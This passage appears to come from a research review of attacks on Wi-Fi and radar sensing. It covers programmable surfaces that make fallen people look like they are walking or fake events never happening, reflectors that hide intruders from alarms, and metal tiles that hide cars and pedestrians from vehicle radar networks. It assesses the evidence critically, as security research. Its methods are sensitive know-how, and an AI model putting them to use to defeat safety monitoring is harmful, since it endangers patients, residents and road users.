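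The attack worked less well from behind a wall. It still reduced how long the alarm was active, but it did not reduce the share of intrusions that triggered the alarm at least once by as much. The wall weakened the artificial fluctuation, so the threshold did not rise enough to hide the intruder's most noticeable movements.

The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's threshold or the exact positions of its devices. The attacker estimates the positions from Wi-Fi signal strength, and the surface reflects a widened beam to allow for errors of about a metre at a distance of 4 m. But the attacker must know in advance how close the surface has to be, and the transmitter must send continuously. The second stage of the attack also depends on the detector adjusting its threshold to recent noise. A fixed threshold would defeat that stage, but it would cause more false alarms or missed intrusions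 whenever the ordinary noise level changed.

The target is a very simple classifier with one adjustable threshold. Zhou and colleagues argue that neural networks are less practical for intrusion detection because they need retraining when the surroundings change. They left attacks on neural networks to future work and did not test a home with several pairs of devices, where an intruder would have to avoid detection by every pair at once.

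### Making a fall look like a walk

A fall causes a strong, sudden change in the channel that is difficult to suppress, so RISiren covers it with a stronger imitation of another activity. In Jiang and colleagues' scenario, a medical centre monitors elderly people through Wi-Fi, and an attacker wants the system to report that someone who has fallen is walking.

The surface alternates between a setting that concentrates its reflection on the receiver and one that suppresses that reflection, which makes the difference between H_a and H_b large. A program times the switching so that the strongest frequency in the spectrogram rises and falls as it does in a recorded walk. Jiang and colleagues chose walking because it lasts longer than most activities and has a distinctive rhythm. A short push would be a worse choice because a classifier might mistake the imitation for a pull.

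Both the settings and the timing affect the attack's success rate. The full method made the classifier output "walking" in 95% of attempts. The success rate was 22% with the same timing but random settings, which is consistent with random settings producing a much weaker reflection. It was below 50% with the strong settings but random or hand-made timing.

In their main test, Jiang and colleagues attacked five classifiers from three published works: a support vector machine, a convolutional network, a naive Bayes classifier, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree. They rebuilt the classifiers and trained them on recordings of seven volunteers. Without an attack, the classifiers were 88% to 97% accurate. With the surface 1 m from the transmitter, and the transmitter 1.5 m from the receiver, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time against each classifier. Across an apartment,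 a bedroom and a corridor, the average success rate was 92% to 94%. The researchers ran ten tests for each variation, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. The similar results across many variations are therefore stronger evidence than any single result.

Jiang and colleagues call RISiren a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the classifier. Kortz and colleagues disagree, arguing that an attacker who imitates one feature must know that the victim's system relies on it. The experiments partly support this objection. All five classifiers use features from the spectrogram, which the surface imitates, so the tests show that the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of classifier processes these features. They don't show that RISiren can impose a chosen label on a system with different inputs. In another test,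 a network that recognised four gestures directly from the channel's amplitude fell below 25% accuracy, about the level of random guessing, but the test didn't measure whether the attacker could choose the wrong answer it gave.

The attacker needs to know the receiver's approximate direction, and the receiver must stay in place. When the receiver was up to 10 degrees away from the expected direction, the average success rate was still 78%. The rate stayed above 80% when the transmitter's direction was wrong by up to 30 degrees. The surface doesn't have to be synchronised with the Wi-Fi devices. It can imitate walking continuously, or a small motion sensor can start the imitation when somebody moves. Additional receivers made the attack harder, because one surface can't concentrate its reflection on all of them. With three receivers, the attack succeeded slightly more than half the time.

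The paper gives a maximum range of 10 m, but the average success rate at that distance was only 10%. Even without an attack, the classifiers mislabelled 3% to 12% of recordings, so this is weak evidence that the surface had any effect. The 67% success rate at 7 m is a more meaningful indication of the range. The decline with distance is unsurprising, because when the surface, transmitter and receiver stand in a line, moving the surface from 1 m to 7 m behind the transmitter reduces the amplitude of its contribution about 24-fold.

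Jiang and colleagues tested attacks through walls using plates of glass, foam, wood, cardboard or plastic instead of walls. They placed the plates between the surface and the transmitter, which were 1 m apart, and the average success rate stayed above 80%. They argue that plasterboard would weaken the signal less than the wood and glass did. This makes an attack through a thin partition plausible, but the result doesn't extend to brick or concrete, or to a surface several metres behind a wall.

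In *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, Staat, Paar and Kumar (2025) provide independent evidence that the imitation works. They rebuilt RISiren in an ordinary office, using a different surface whose elements have only two states. Although nobody moved, the spectrograms closely resembled those of a person walking and a person standing up. They compared the spectrograms by eye and did not report how a classifier would have labelled them.

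Jiang and colleagues also tested the attack against two existing methods for detecting interference. One checks for lost packets and the other for weak correlations between subcarriers, and neither measurement crossed its alarm threshold. But both methods detect competing transmissions, which a reflecting surface doesn't produce, so this result is little evidence of how detectors designed for reflected signals would perform. Kortz and colleagues later developed a physical deepfake, which reproduces the recorded channel itself instead of only its strongest Doppler frequency.

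Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* that large-scale commercial use of programmable surfaces and publicly documented attacks both remain limited. If buildings adopt such surfaces to improve reception, attackers may not need to bring their own. They warn that someone who takes over a surface's controller could redirect signals or create targeted interference with a few commands.

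### Hiding residents from an eavesdropper

Encryption doesn't prevent a stranger from sensing movement through Wi-Fi, because the symbols that receivers use to estimate the channel are unencrypted. Staat, Mulzer and colleagues (2021), in *IRShield*, studied an eavesdropper who stands outside a building and measures how strongly the amplitude of this channel fluctuates. The eavesdropper first records a quiet period and then reports movement whenever the fluctuation exceeds

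u = median + C × MAD

where the median and the median absolute deviation, MAD, come from the quiet recording. The original attack uses C = 11 to avoid false alarms.

IRShield places a programmable surface beside the resident's router and changes its setting at random. Some changes affect only a few elements, while others reverse all of them, which changes the sign of H_surface. The surface also pauses at random, so the amount of fluctuation varies as it would if people were moving about. The eavesdropper's supposedly quiet recording therefore contains large fluctuations, which raise the threshold, and later fluctuations from real movement are harder to distinguish from artificial ones. A defender can't calculate the best setting without knowing where the eavesdropper is. Random settings reflect more weakly, so IRShield compensates by keeping the surface close to the router.

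The researchers tested it in a 7.5 by 5.5 m office, with the surface 30 cm from the router. A rotating aluminium sheet provided repeatable movement at 20 positions. The table gives the average share of measurements in which the eavesdropper detected the movement, for two router positions and two eavesdropper positions. The adapted threshold is the lowest one that caused no false alarms in the quiet recording.

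| Router and eavesdropper | Original threshold, no surface | Original threshold, IRShield | Adapted threshold, no surface | Adapted threshold, IRShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router 1, position A | 35% | 0% | 64% | 3% |
| Router 1, position B | 76% | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Router 2, position A | 78% | 0% | 94% | 28% |
| Router 2, position B | 100% | 5% | 100% | 39% |

The best-known result, a detection rate of 5% or less, applies to an eavesdropper who keeps the original threshold. One who knows about the defence can adapt and detect up to 39% of the movement. The remaining risk depends on the router's position. In the last two rows, the direct path from the router to the eavesdropper crosses much of the room, and a person blocking it changes the channel more than the surface can. The surface therefore protects better when people rarely walk between the router and a place open to the public.

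IRShield had almost no effect on ordinary communication. In a test with 200,000 packets, the share that arrived with errors changed very little, because its random settings improve the channel about as often as they worsen it. But the fluctuations they cause would also disrupt a fall detector or burglar alarm that the residents wanted to use.

An eavesdropper might be able to remove the artificial fluctuations by averaging. When the surface reverses all its elements, the channel changes from S + H_surface to S − H_surface, where S contains all the other paths, so the average of the two measurements is S. Averaging requires a stable phase from one packet to the next, which ordinary Wi-Fi receivers don't provide. As a precaution, a defender could replace the complete reversal with another random change.

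A more practical countermeasure is a second surface, which reflects another copy of the signal that can partly cancel the artificial changes. Staat, Paar and Kumar placed one beside the eavesdropper's receiver and searched for a fixed setting that reduced the fluctuations there. This raised the detection of human movement from 45% to 86%. When the protective surface faced the eavesdropper, measurements with and without movement still overlapped considerably, but when it faced away, the eavesdropper could separate them almost perfectly.

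*Invisible Walls* (2026) aims to obscure an eavesdropper's measurements while letting authorised devices continue to communicate and sense. It constructs a limited set of surface settings and activates one at random in each time slot. However, a limited set could be easier to counter than IRShield's continually changing settings. Staat, Paar and Kumar found this weakness in Protego, an older system that protects communication using only four settings. They used a second surface to reduce the eavesdropper's error rate from 76% to 0.1%.

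A protective surface can also replace a signal with a false one instead of hiding it in random changes. Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* describes MetaHeart, a surface that reflects a false heartbeat to a 77 GHz radar. The wavelength at this frequency is 3.9 mm, so a chest movement of a third of a millimetre changes the phase of the echo by about 60 degrees. A surface can produce the same phase change without moving. In laboratory tests, MetaHeart misled the radar's heartbeat estimate with an accuracy above 98%. It can also make the radar detect a person in an empty room.

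## Programmable surfaces that reproduce the channel of an event that never happened

RISiren imitates the strongest frequency of a walk, but the channel still jumps between two values, which no walking person would cause. In November 2026, Kortz and colleagues used a programmable surface to reproduce the recorded channel of an event moment by moment. They call the result a physical deepfake: a measurement that an attacker produces by manipulating the surroundings, in order to imitate the measurement of an event that is not happening. For example, a Wi-Fi sensor could detect a person walking through a room when the room is empty.

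### Three levels of success

Let M(e) be the measurement that the false event e would have produced, and M(c) the measurement that the attacker produces with a sequence c of surface settings. Let Φ be the software that extracts features from a measurement, and g the function that turns features into a label. The attacker can succeed at three levels, from weakest to strongest:

- At the inference level, the system gives the same label as for the real event: g(Φ(M(c))) = g(Φ(M(e))).
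- At the feature level, the extracted features are nearly the same: Φ(M(c)) ≈ Φ(M(e)).
- At the measurement level, the raw channel estimates match: D(M(c), M(e)) ≤ δ, where D is a measure of distance and δ a tolerance that depends on how much repeated measurements of one channel differ anyway.

If an attacker reproduces the measurements a real walk would have produced, even a perfect classifier should output "walking", whereas an adversarial example relies on the classifier's errors. The attacker doesn't need to know Φ or g, because matching the measurements is enough.

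RISiren works without knowledge of the classifier but relies on the victim using a Doppler spectrogram, and Kortz and colleagues dispute its description as a black-box attack. When they reproduced it, the Doppler spectrum looked right but the raw channel had a rectangular pattern, although Jiang and colleagues describe the interference as almost indistinguishable from natural multipath. A physical deepfake avoids this pattern but requires much more knowledge of the channel. Its attacker has to predict how each setting of the surface will change the victim's measurement, while RISiren's attacker needs only the receiver's approximate direction.

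### Predicting the effect of a setting

The paths that the surface adds have to replace the paths that a moving body would have added:

H_static + H_surface(c) ≈ H_static + H_event

The attacker starts with a recording of the event and looks for a surface setting to reproduce each moment of it. The surface has 256 two-state elements, far too many to try every setting. The attacker also can't measure each element's contribution separately, and so can't add the contributions up.

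Kortz and colleagues therefore train a surrogate network to predict the channel from the states of the elements. One part adds up a learned contribution for each element. Another treats the 16 by 16 grid as a small image and learns how neighbouring elements interact. They train the network on known settings and the channels measured with them.

The search then compares the channel predicted by the surrogate with the recorded one, calculates which changes to the elements would reduce the difference, and repeats this until it finds a good setting. It evaluates only settings that the surface can display. The attacker can calculate the whole sequence of settings in advance and play it back at the speed of the original recording.

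In a new environment, the surrogate needed about 30,000 measurements before its error fell to the level of the measurement noise, which takes about 65 minutes at the laboratory's 0.13 seconds per measurement. After a small change, in which the receiving antennas moved along a track, an already trained surrogate needed fewer than 1,000 new measurements, or about two minutes.

If the attacker collects these measurements in the victim's room, the changing settings also disturb the victim's sensor. Kortz and colleagues argue that random settings look like noise rather than a plausible event. But an intrusion detector like the one Zhou and colleagues attacked sounds an alarm at any unusual fluctuation, so it might react before the attack begins.

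### Five ways to learn the channel

The attacker can't read the victim's sensor, so the training measurements must come from somewhere else. Kortz and colleagues tested five sources, which the table lists from most to least knowledge of the victim's channel.

| Setting | Source of the attacker's knowledge | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | The channel is the same in both directions, so the transmitter can measure it too | Control the device whose signals the victim uses for sensing |
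| Feedback eavesdropper | Unencrypted beamforming feedback (BFI) | Listen to the victim's Wi-Fi traffic |
| Physical replica | Measurements in a copy of the victim's setup | Inspect the room and rebuild the setup elsewhere |
| Mirrored antenna | Measurements at a position that mirrors the victim's antenna | Hide an antenna in the victim's room |
| Object cloning | The reflection of one object, measured during a single visit | Replace the object with the surface |

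The first setting could arise in a public Wi-Fi network whose router uses signals from unknown visitors' devices to sense movement, because any visitor could be the dishonest partner. In all five settings, the attacker also needs access to the room to install the surface.

### One setting for 2,064 channel values

Kortz and colleagues measure the quality of a deepfake by its normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which is the energy of the difference between the produced and target channels divided by the energy of the target channel. They express it in decibels and average it over all moments. An NMSE of −20 dB means the difference has 1% of the target channel's energy, or 10% of its amplitude.

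To test the dishonest partner, the researchers used a laboratory instrument that measured the channel on each of the 16 links between four transmitting and four receiving antennas, at 129 frequencies across 160 MHz. They recorded a person walking, clapping and sitting down, then reproduced the recordings with the surface. The first row of the table covers all three events, and the next three rows come from the clapping recording.

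| What one setting had to match | Complex values | NMSE | Error as a share of amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link, one frequency | 1 | −37.3 to −36.3 dB | 1.4–1.5% |
| 16 links, one frequency | 16 | −35.2 dB | 1.7% |
| One link, all frequencies | 129 | −34.1 dB | 2.0% |
| 16 links, all frequencies | 2,064 | −26.7 dB | 4.6% |
| Repeated measurement of an unchanged channel | – | −41.1 dB | 0.9% |

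Matching a channel over time is relatively easy because the surface can change its setting from moment to moment. Matching it across frequencies and antennas is harder because the receiver measures all of them under the same setting. Specifying a real number to one part in a hundred takes about 6.6 binary choices, so a complex number takes about 13. The surface has 256 binary choices, so by this rough count a single setting can match at most 19 unrelated complex numbers at that precision.

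The error grows more slowly than this count suggests because the 2,064 values are closely related. The measured frequencies are only 1.25 MHz apart, so neighbouring frequencies have nearly the same channel. If two paths differ by 3 m, for example, a peak in the channel's strength and the next valley are 40 steps apart. A larger room with longer echoes would make the values less alike and the channel harder for the surface to reproduce.

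The instrument was also too slow to follow fast movement on all 16 links. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 13 cm, more than two wavelengths, during one complete measurement. The experiment is good evidence that the surface can reproduce a given set of channel values, but weaker evidence that it can reproduce every detail of a clap at the speed real Wi-Fi sensors record one.

### When is a match good enough?

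Kortz and colleagues count a moment as faked if its error is below a threshold that genuine repeated measurements exceed only 1% of the time. With a low-noise sensor, even small errors exceed this threshold, and the success rate fell further as they added links or widened the band. The deepfake of clapping across all 16 links and 160 MHz reproduced the coarse shape of the event but failed the test.

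Part of this decline comes from the test, because random noise averages out over many values and the threshold becomes stricter as their number grows. If the noise in each value is independent, the threshold is 4.6 times the average noise energy when the test uses one value and 1.05 times when it uses 2,064. An attacker with the same error per value can therefore pass on one link and fail on sixteen.

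The researchers also added artificial noise to imitate poorer sensors. The success rate approached 100% as the noise increased to −7 dB, the highest level they tested. At that level, two measurements of the same channel differ by about 45% of its amplitude. If a movement changes the channel by 20%, a sensor with a single narrow link could hardly distinguish the movement from an empty room, so the attacker would often pass the test even with the surface switched off. The high success rates against very noisy sensors are not good evidence of what the surface can do.

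Kortz and colleagues regard the measured success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve in practice. Two real claps differ by far more than the measurement noise, so a sensor has to accept imperfect matches. This is a good reason to expect that some imperfect deepfakes will still receive the intended label, but a deepfake that fails the strict test is no longer guaranteed to deceive every classifier. Its success again depends on which features the victim's classifier uses and how it responds to errors in them.

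### Spoofing breathing through beamforming feedback

Many sensing systems use beamforming feedback information (BFI) instead of the full channel state information (CSI), because BFI is easy to get from ordinary devices. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) lists systems that use it to recognise gestures, locate people and monitor their breathing. *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 73% of newer Wi-Fi devices send this feedback, while only about 6% of devices let a listener capture CSI. From 20 m away, the paper's attack correctly recognised occupied homes 82.7% of the time and empty ones 96.7% of the time.

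Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, explain how a device calculates the feedback. After estimating the channel matrix H for each subcarrier, the device splits it into three factors:

H = U S V†

V contains the directions in which the router should transmit, and S contains the strength of each. (The dagger means the matrix is transposed and its phases reversed.) The device sends back only the leading columns of V, compressed into a few angles, along with an average signal-to-noise ratio for each data stream.

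In the simplest case, the router has two antennas and the device has one, so the channel consists of two complex numbers, h₁ and h₂. The feedback then contains two angles, ψ and φ, with

tan ψ = |h₂| / |h₁|  and  φ = arg h₂ − arg h₁

The angles describe the ratio of the amplitudes of h₁ and h₂ and the difference between their phases. If a movement changes both by the same factor, neither angle changes. *Path to Diversity* (2026), a guide to Wi-Fi sensing, accordingly describes BFI as more stable but less detailed than CSI. An attacker therefore has fewer numbers to match when imitating BFI than when imitating CSI.

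Eavesdropping also gives the attacker exactly the data that the victim's system will process. In the test by Kortz and colleagues, the attacker recorded the feedback while a person breathed 10 times a minute, trained the surrogate to predict the feedback for each setting, and reproduced the recording with the surface. The surface changes the channel, and a legitimate device measures and reports it correctly, so the attacker doesn't forge any messages and a digital signature on the report would be valid.

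Three published methods then estimated the breathing rate from the genuine recording and from the deepfake. LeakyBeam (Xiao and colleagues) gave 10.5 breaths per minute for the genuine recording and 9.8 for the deepfake. A method by Kanda and colleagues gave 10.0 for both, and BFMSense gave 10.2 for both. The attack used no information about any of the three methods.

The result shows that a false breathing rate can pass through genuine feedback, but it is a fairly easy test of the deepfake's accuracy. Breathing is slow and regular, and an estimator that picks out the strongest rhythm might return the same rate if the surface alternated between two settings every three seconds. Kortz and colleagues report no such comparison, and they used only one breathing rate. An irregular rhythm, or a system that also checks the shape of each breath, would be a harder test.

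Unencrypted feedback may also put systems that use CSI at risk. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the CSI from overheard BFI accurately enough to deceive systems that use the channel to authenticate devices and people or to generate secret keys. They succeeded more than 93% of the time on the first attempt when the device had one antenna, and 73% of the time within five attempts when it had several. An attacker might use the same reconstruction to train a surrogate for a CSI sensor, but neither team tested this.

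### What a replica costs the attacker

If the victim sends no readable feedback, the attacker can build a copy of the setup. Kortz and colleagues placed the same types of devices and antennas in another room with the same geometry, trained the surrogate there, and then moved the surface to the victim's setup. When they applied the same random surface settings in both setups, the channel responses had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.96 between repeated measurements in the victim's setup.

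Judging by the squared correlations, a linear prediction from the replica explains about 53% of the variation in how the victim's channel responds to the surface, while one from an earlier measurement in the victim's own room explains about 92%. The attacker can copy the positions of the devices, but the walls and furniture of another room produce different echoes. Kortz and colleagues suggest that a ray-traced simulation could replace the physical copy, but such simulations have large geometric errors, so one might well match the victim's room less closely than the copy does.

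With a mirrored antenna, the attacker doesn't need to copy the room. The attacker hides this antenna where it mirrors the victim's antenna across the line through the transmitter and the surface. The surface uses only settings that reflect a beam in one direction, which leaves the attacker far fewer settings to choose from. For each moment of the event, the attacker finds the beam that best reproduces it at the mirrored antenna, then sends that beam's mirror image towards the victim. The more alike the echoes on the two sides are, the better this works.

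The average error (NMSE) over a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel was −14.7 dB with the replica and −14.5 dB with the mirrored antenna, or about 18% of the channel's amplitude in both cases. This error may be serious because NMSE is measured relative to the whole channel, including the static paths. If a person's movement contributes 20% of the amplitude, an 18% error is almost as large as that contribution.

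### Did the classifier accept the false activities?

To test whether such deepfakes are still good enough, Kortz and colleagues trained a small neural network on Doppler spectrograms of five activities: clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It correctly identified the activity in 92.0% of genuine recordings from the victim's receiver. The table shows how often it gave the intended label to the attacker's own genuine recordings, to the deepfakes made from them, and to deepfakes whose moments the researchers had shuffled. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

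| Input | Physical replica | Mirrored antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's genuine recordings | 46.7% | 90.7% |
| Physical deepfakes | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Shuffled deepfakes | 20.7% | 19.3% |

The replica attack loses most of its accuracy before the attacker uses the surface. The classifier recognised fewer than half of the attacker's genuine recordings from the other room, where the attacker also had to perform the activities separately. With the mirrored antenna, the attacker recorded the same performances as the victim, and the classifier recognised nearly all of those recordings.

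When the surface reproduced the recordings, each attack kept slightly more than half of the genuine recordings' margin over guessing. Better recordings would therefore help an attacker with a replica more than a better surface would. The replica's result also varied widely across the five rounds of testing, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points, so its lead over guessing is less certain than the mirrored antenna's.

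The classifier mislabelled many of the deepfakes as clapping or walking. The surface's error changes from one Wi-Fi packet to the next, which adds noise across the whole Doppler spectrogram and hides slow activities such as sitting down. This bias helps an attacker who wants to simulate walking. The classifier tended to label even the shuffled deepfakes "walking", so some successes with that label may not require a good imitation.

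RISiren made classifiers report walking in more than 94% of attempts at close range, even though it reproduces the channel much less faithfully than the physical deepfake. The surfaces, activities and classifiers were different, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, they illustrate that an attacker who knows which feature matters to the classifier can do well without matching the rest of the channel. The physical deepfake is more useful when the attacker doesn't know the feature or when the victim also inspects the raw channel.

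### Independent evidence from synthetic training data

In *Towards Metasurface-Assisted Sample Synthesis for Wi-Fi Human Sensing*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already used a surface to replay human movement for a harmless purpose. They wanted to train activity classifiers without asking volunteers to repeat the same movements in every room. They recorded seven activities once, then replayed them in several environments with a 128-element surface. A classifier trained only on the replayed movements recognised 68.8% of real human activities, close to the 73% achieved by training on human recordings.

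Their surface also left traces that a real body would not. When they tried to imitate an object with a Doppler shift of 20 Hz, extra lines appeared at 40 and 60 Hz and at the corresponding negative frequencies, mainly because changing an element's phase also changed the strength of its reflection. Classifiers trained only on the replayed movements often confused approaching with moving away.

A filter that removed weak parts of the spectrogram raised the accuracy from 68.8% to 91.8%. A sensing system that removes weak components to reduce noise may therefore also remove the traces that distinguish a replayed movement from a real one. Kortz and colleagues match phase and amplitude together, so their deepfakes need not contain the same extra lines, but the noise from one packet to the next is a different kind of trace.

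### Cloning an object

In the remaining scenario, the attacker imitates an object instead of the victim's channel. They measure the object's reflection during one visit, find a matching surface configuration in their own laboratory, and later put the surface in the object's place. They can also move the surface to imitate the object's movement.

Kortz and colleagues used a programmable surface to clone the reflections of three objects: a cardboard sheet with an X in metal tape, another with a Y, and an irregular metal object. Each clone had to match the original reflection at seven neighbouring antennas and 57 frequencies, a total of 399 complex values. The errors were −17.2, −19.1 and −15.1 dB. The two most similar objects, the X and the Y, differed by −11.2 dB, so each clone was closer to its original than any two objects were to each other. This remained true when the researchers moved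 the surface through 89 positions over 44 cm without changing its setting.

An attacker can use the clone without knowing where the sensor is, as long as the sensor lies within the directions that the seven antennas cover. But this experiment measured only the similarity of reflections and did not include a sensing system. An error of −15.1 dB is about 18% of the amplitude, which a low-noise sensor could detect if it had a record of the original object. The objects were rigid, so moving a clone with one fixed setting could plausibly imitate them, but it would not reproduce the separate movements of a walking person's arms and legs.

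### What the attack still requires

The attack works only if the room stays much as it was when the attacker learned the channel. If someone moves a device or enters the room, the calculated settings become outdated. A dishonest partner or feedback eavesdropper can keep measuring and update the surrogate, but an attacker who relied on a replica has no direct way of noticing the change.

The attack also assumes that no real event happens at the same time. If somebody falls while the surface imitates walking, the sensor receives signals from both. To hide the fall completely, the surface would have to know the fall's effect on the channel immediately and cancel it as it happens. RISiren instead covers a fall with a stronger signal. The physical deepfake experiments are therefore evidence that an attacker can invent an event, but not that an attacker can conceal a real one.

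Distance is another limitation. In the laboratory, the surface was 20 cm from the transmitting antennas, and the receiver was 1 to 1.5 m away. In open space, the amplitude of the surface's reflection would be about a twentieth as large at 2 m from both devices as at 20 cm from one and 1 m from the other. Kortz and colleagues reply that the surface only has to match the reflection of a person, which also weakens with distance, and that a larger surface would help. A greater range is therefore plausible, but in their tests of false activities they always placed the surface close to one of the devices.

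Finally, the attacker needs a recording of the event. Kortz and colleagues argue that it need not match the victim's room exactly, because a useful sensing system has to recognise the same activity in different surroundings. Their own classifier did this poorly, recognising only 46.7% of the genuine recordings from the replica. A system that worked reliably in unfamiliar rooms would also accept recordings that an attacker made somewhere else.

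## Passive reflectors and coverings against radar

A programmable surface needs electronics, power and a timed sequence of settings, but a plain piece of metal or absorbing material may be enough against a radar. A radar system classifies an object from its echo, which an attacker can change by covering the object or putting something next to it.

### How a radar classifier perceives an object

The short-range radars discussed here transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. For an object at range R, the difference between the two frequencies is

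f = 2BR / (cT)

where B is the range of frequencies in one chirp, T the chirp's duration and c the speed of light. The radar can separate two objects at the same angle and speed only if their ranges differ by at least c/(2B), which is 30 cm when B is 500 MHz. It calculates the angle from the phase difference between neighbouring receiving antennas. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, a phase difference of 90 degrees means that the echo comes from 30 degrees to one side. The radar gets the object's speed from the Doppler shift, which it measures across successive chirps.

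Software then records echo strength in a grid of range and angle, or range and speed. A simple detector reports an object wherever the echo is strong enough. A neural network can also use the pattern of echoes. A car is many wavelengths across, so its panels and edges act as separate scattering points, and their relative strengths and positions help the network distinguish the car from a pedestrian.

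### Changing an echo without transmitting

The strength of an object's echo depends on its radar cross-section, σ. This is the area that would have to catch the incoming wave and scatter it equally in all directions to return the same echo. The received power is

P_received = P G² λ² σ / ( (4π)³ R⁴ )

where P is the transmitted power, G the gain of the antenna and λ the wavelength. Range appears to the fourth power because the wave spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back.

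A covering must remove nearly all of a large object's echo to hide it from a simple detector, because detection range is proportional to the fourth root of radar cross-section. Suppose a radar can just detect a car with a cross-section of 10 m² at a range of 150 m. A covering that removes 99% of the echo's power reduces the cross-section to 0.1 m² and the detection range to 47 m, which another car travelling at 100 km/h covers in 1.7 seconds. A covering that removes half of the power reduces the range only to 126 m.

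Adding an echo is much easier. A flat metal plate of area A facing the radar has a cross-section of 4πA²/λ². At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radars, a plate only 10 cm square has a cross-section of about 83 m², eight times that of the car in the example. But the plate acts as a mirror, so turning it by about 1.1 degrees deflects the wave away from the radar and reduces the echo to almost nothing.

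An added echo can also make an object seem to move. If a strong reflector stands near a weakly reflecting object, a detector that keeps only the strongest echo in the area reports the reflector's position instead of the object's. Cancelling an echo with one of opposite phase is much harder, because at 77 GHz moving a reflector by 1 mm turns cancellation into reinforcement.

### Hiding a car from a neural network

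In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) showed that a neural network can fail to detect a car whose echo is still strong. They attached small metal-covered objects to the back of a parked car. Each object is made of many tiles set at different angles, so the tiles return different amounts of power to the radar. A program chose the angles in simulation so that the network would miss the car at many distances, from many directions and against many backgrounds.

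The researchers mounted a millimetre-wave radar on a second car and drove it towards the parked one from 20 m to 2 m. The classifier was RODNet, a convolutional network that takes a sequence of range-and-angle maps and outputs the position and type of each object. They made ten approaches in each of four environments, with and without the attack. RODNet detected the car in 95% of about 2,200 radar frames without the attack and in 7% of about 2,300 frames with it. It never detected the altered car beyond 8 m, and detected it in 20% of frames at closer range. At 30 km/h, a car covers 8 m in about one second.

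The two objects together covered only 0.06 m², far too little to remove the echo of a whole car. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much each part of the car contributed to RODNet's decision and found that a few small areas contributed most, and the tiles changed the echoes from those areas. The pattern mattered more than the amount of metal, since two randomly placed metal boards with twice the total area hid the car in only 7% of frames, hardly more than the 5% that RODNet missed without any attack.

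In a separate test, objects in a backpack reduced the detection of a pedestrian from 89% to 5% of frames.

The attack works less well when the attacker doesn't know the network. Objects designed for RODNet hid the car from three other radar networks in 50% to 72% of frames. The same objects hid a different sedan in 88% of frames in a road test, but hid an SUV in only 38% of simulated frames. The experiments tested detection frame by frame, not a complete driving system. A system that tracks objects over time might respond to the occasional detections at close range or discard them as false alarms.

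*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) points out that the attack may fail against detectors that don't use a trained network, because it exploits what a network has learned. Most driving systems also have cameras, and some have laser scanners. The same survey describes a later attack on all three sensors at once, which uses metal foil against the radar, printed patterns against the camera, and a mixture of reflecting and absorbing parts against the laser scanner.

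### Misleading the measurements themselves

*MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) attacked the range, angle and speed measurements that a radar computes before any classification. Its passive tags absorb the wave, reflect it, or let through only waves whose electric field points in one direction. The experiments used an inexpensive 24 GHz radar with standard signal processing and no neural network. They took place in 20 settings, including roads and car parks, with people, cars, rocks and other objects, usually 4 m from the radar.

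The attack succeeded in 97% of trials for range, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. A trial counted as successful if the error exceeded 0.9 m for range, 10 degrees for angle or 0.19 metres per second for speed. A range trial also counted if the radar missed a real object or reported one that wasn't there. The percentages therefore measure how often the radar was badly wrong, not how often it gave a value the attacker had chosen. The average range error was 1.3 m, not far above the threshold, but the average angle error was 38 degrees.

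In one scenario, a strongly reflecting roadside sign made a pedestrian in front of the radar disappear from its output 89% of the time, and the radar reported only the sign, about 40 degrees to the side. In another, a tag hanging from a drone produced a false obstacle 95% of the time. Most tests used a stationary radar. When the radar moved towards the object at 1 metre per second, the success rates for range and angle were still 92% and 93%.

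These results don't carry over directly to current car radars. Zhu and colleagues point out that the absorbing material works only between 18 and 40 GHz, far below the 77 GHz those radars use. Metal reflects at all these frequencies, so the reflecting tags don't have the same limitation. The 24 GHz radar also separated objects only if they were about 0.75 to 0.9 m apart in range, so one echo could more easily cover another. *mmVanish*, a short follow-up from 2025, extends the hiding attack to several radars.

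### Raising the threshold around an intruder

Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, hid a moving intruder by adding echoes. Their victim was a 61 GHz radar with an adaptive threshold. For each cell of its range-and-speed grid, the detector averages the strength of N surrounding cells and reports an object if the cell's own strength exceeds

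threshold = N ( p^(−1/N) − 1 ) × average

where p is the chance of a false alarm in an empty cell. In the experiment, p was 1 in 100,000 and N was 56, which puts the threshold at about 13 times the average. A neighbouring echo as strong as the intruder's raises the threshold by 23% of the intruder's strength, so five such echoes are enough to hide the intruder.

The intruder therefore carries several reflectors at slightly different distances from the radar, moving at slightly different speeds. Each one raises the threshold for the intruder and for the other reflectors, which would otherwise give the attack away. The programmable surface in *RIStealth* also raised a detector's threshold, but by adding noise over time, whereas these reflectors add simultaneous echoes at neighbouring ranges and speeds.

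The researchers tested the attack outdoors with a robot that approached the radar from 15 m to 10 m. Without the reflectors, the radar detected the robot in every frame. With them, it detected no moving object in 44% of frames, averaged over ten runs. It missed a person carrying the reflectors in only 15% of frames, because a body is larger and its parts move at different speeds. Adding absorbing foam to the person's chest raised this to 39%. In a corridor, the radar missed the robot in 34% of frames. The researchers suspect that echoes from the walls disturbed the small differences in range and speed that the attack depends on.

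These figures are too low to defeat an alarm that reacts to a single detection. The robot's approach took about 17 seconds and the radar recorded 40 frames per second, so a concealment rate of 44% leaves more than 350 frames in which the radar detected something. The attack would be more useful against a system that requires an unbroken series of detections.

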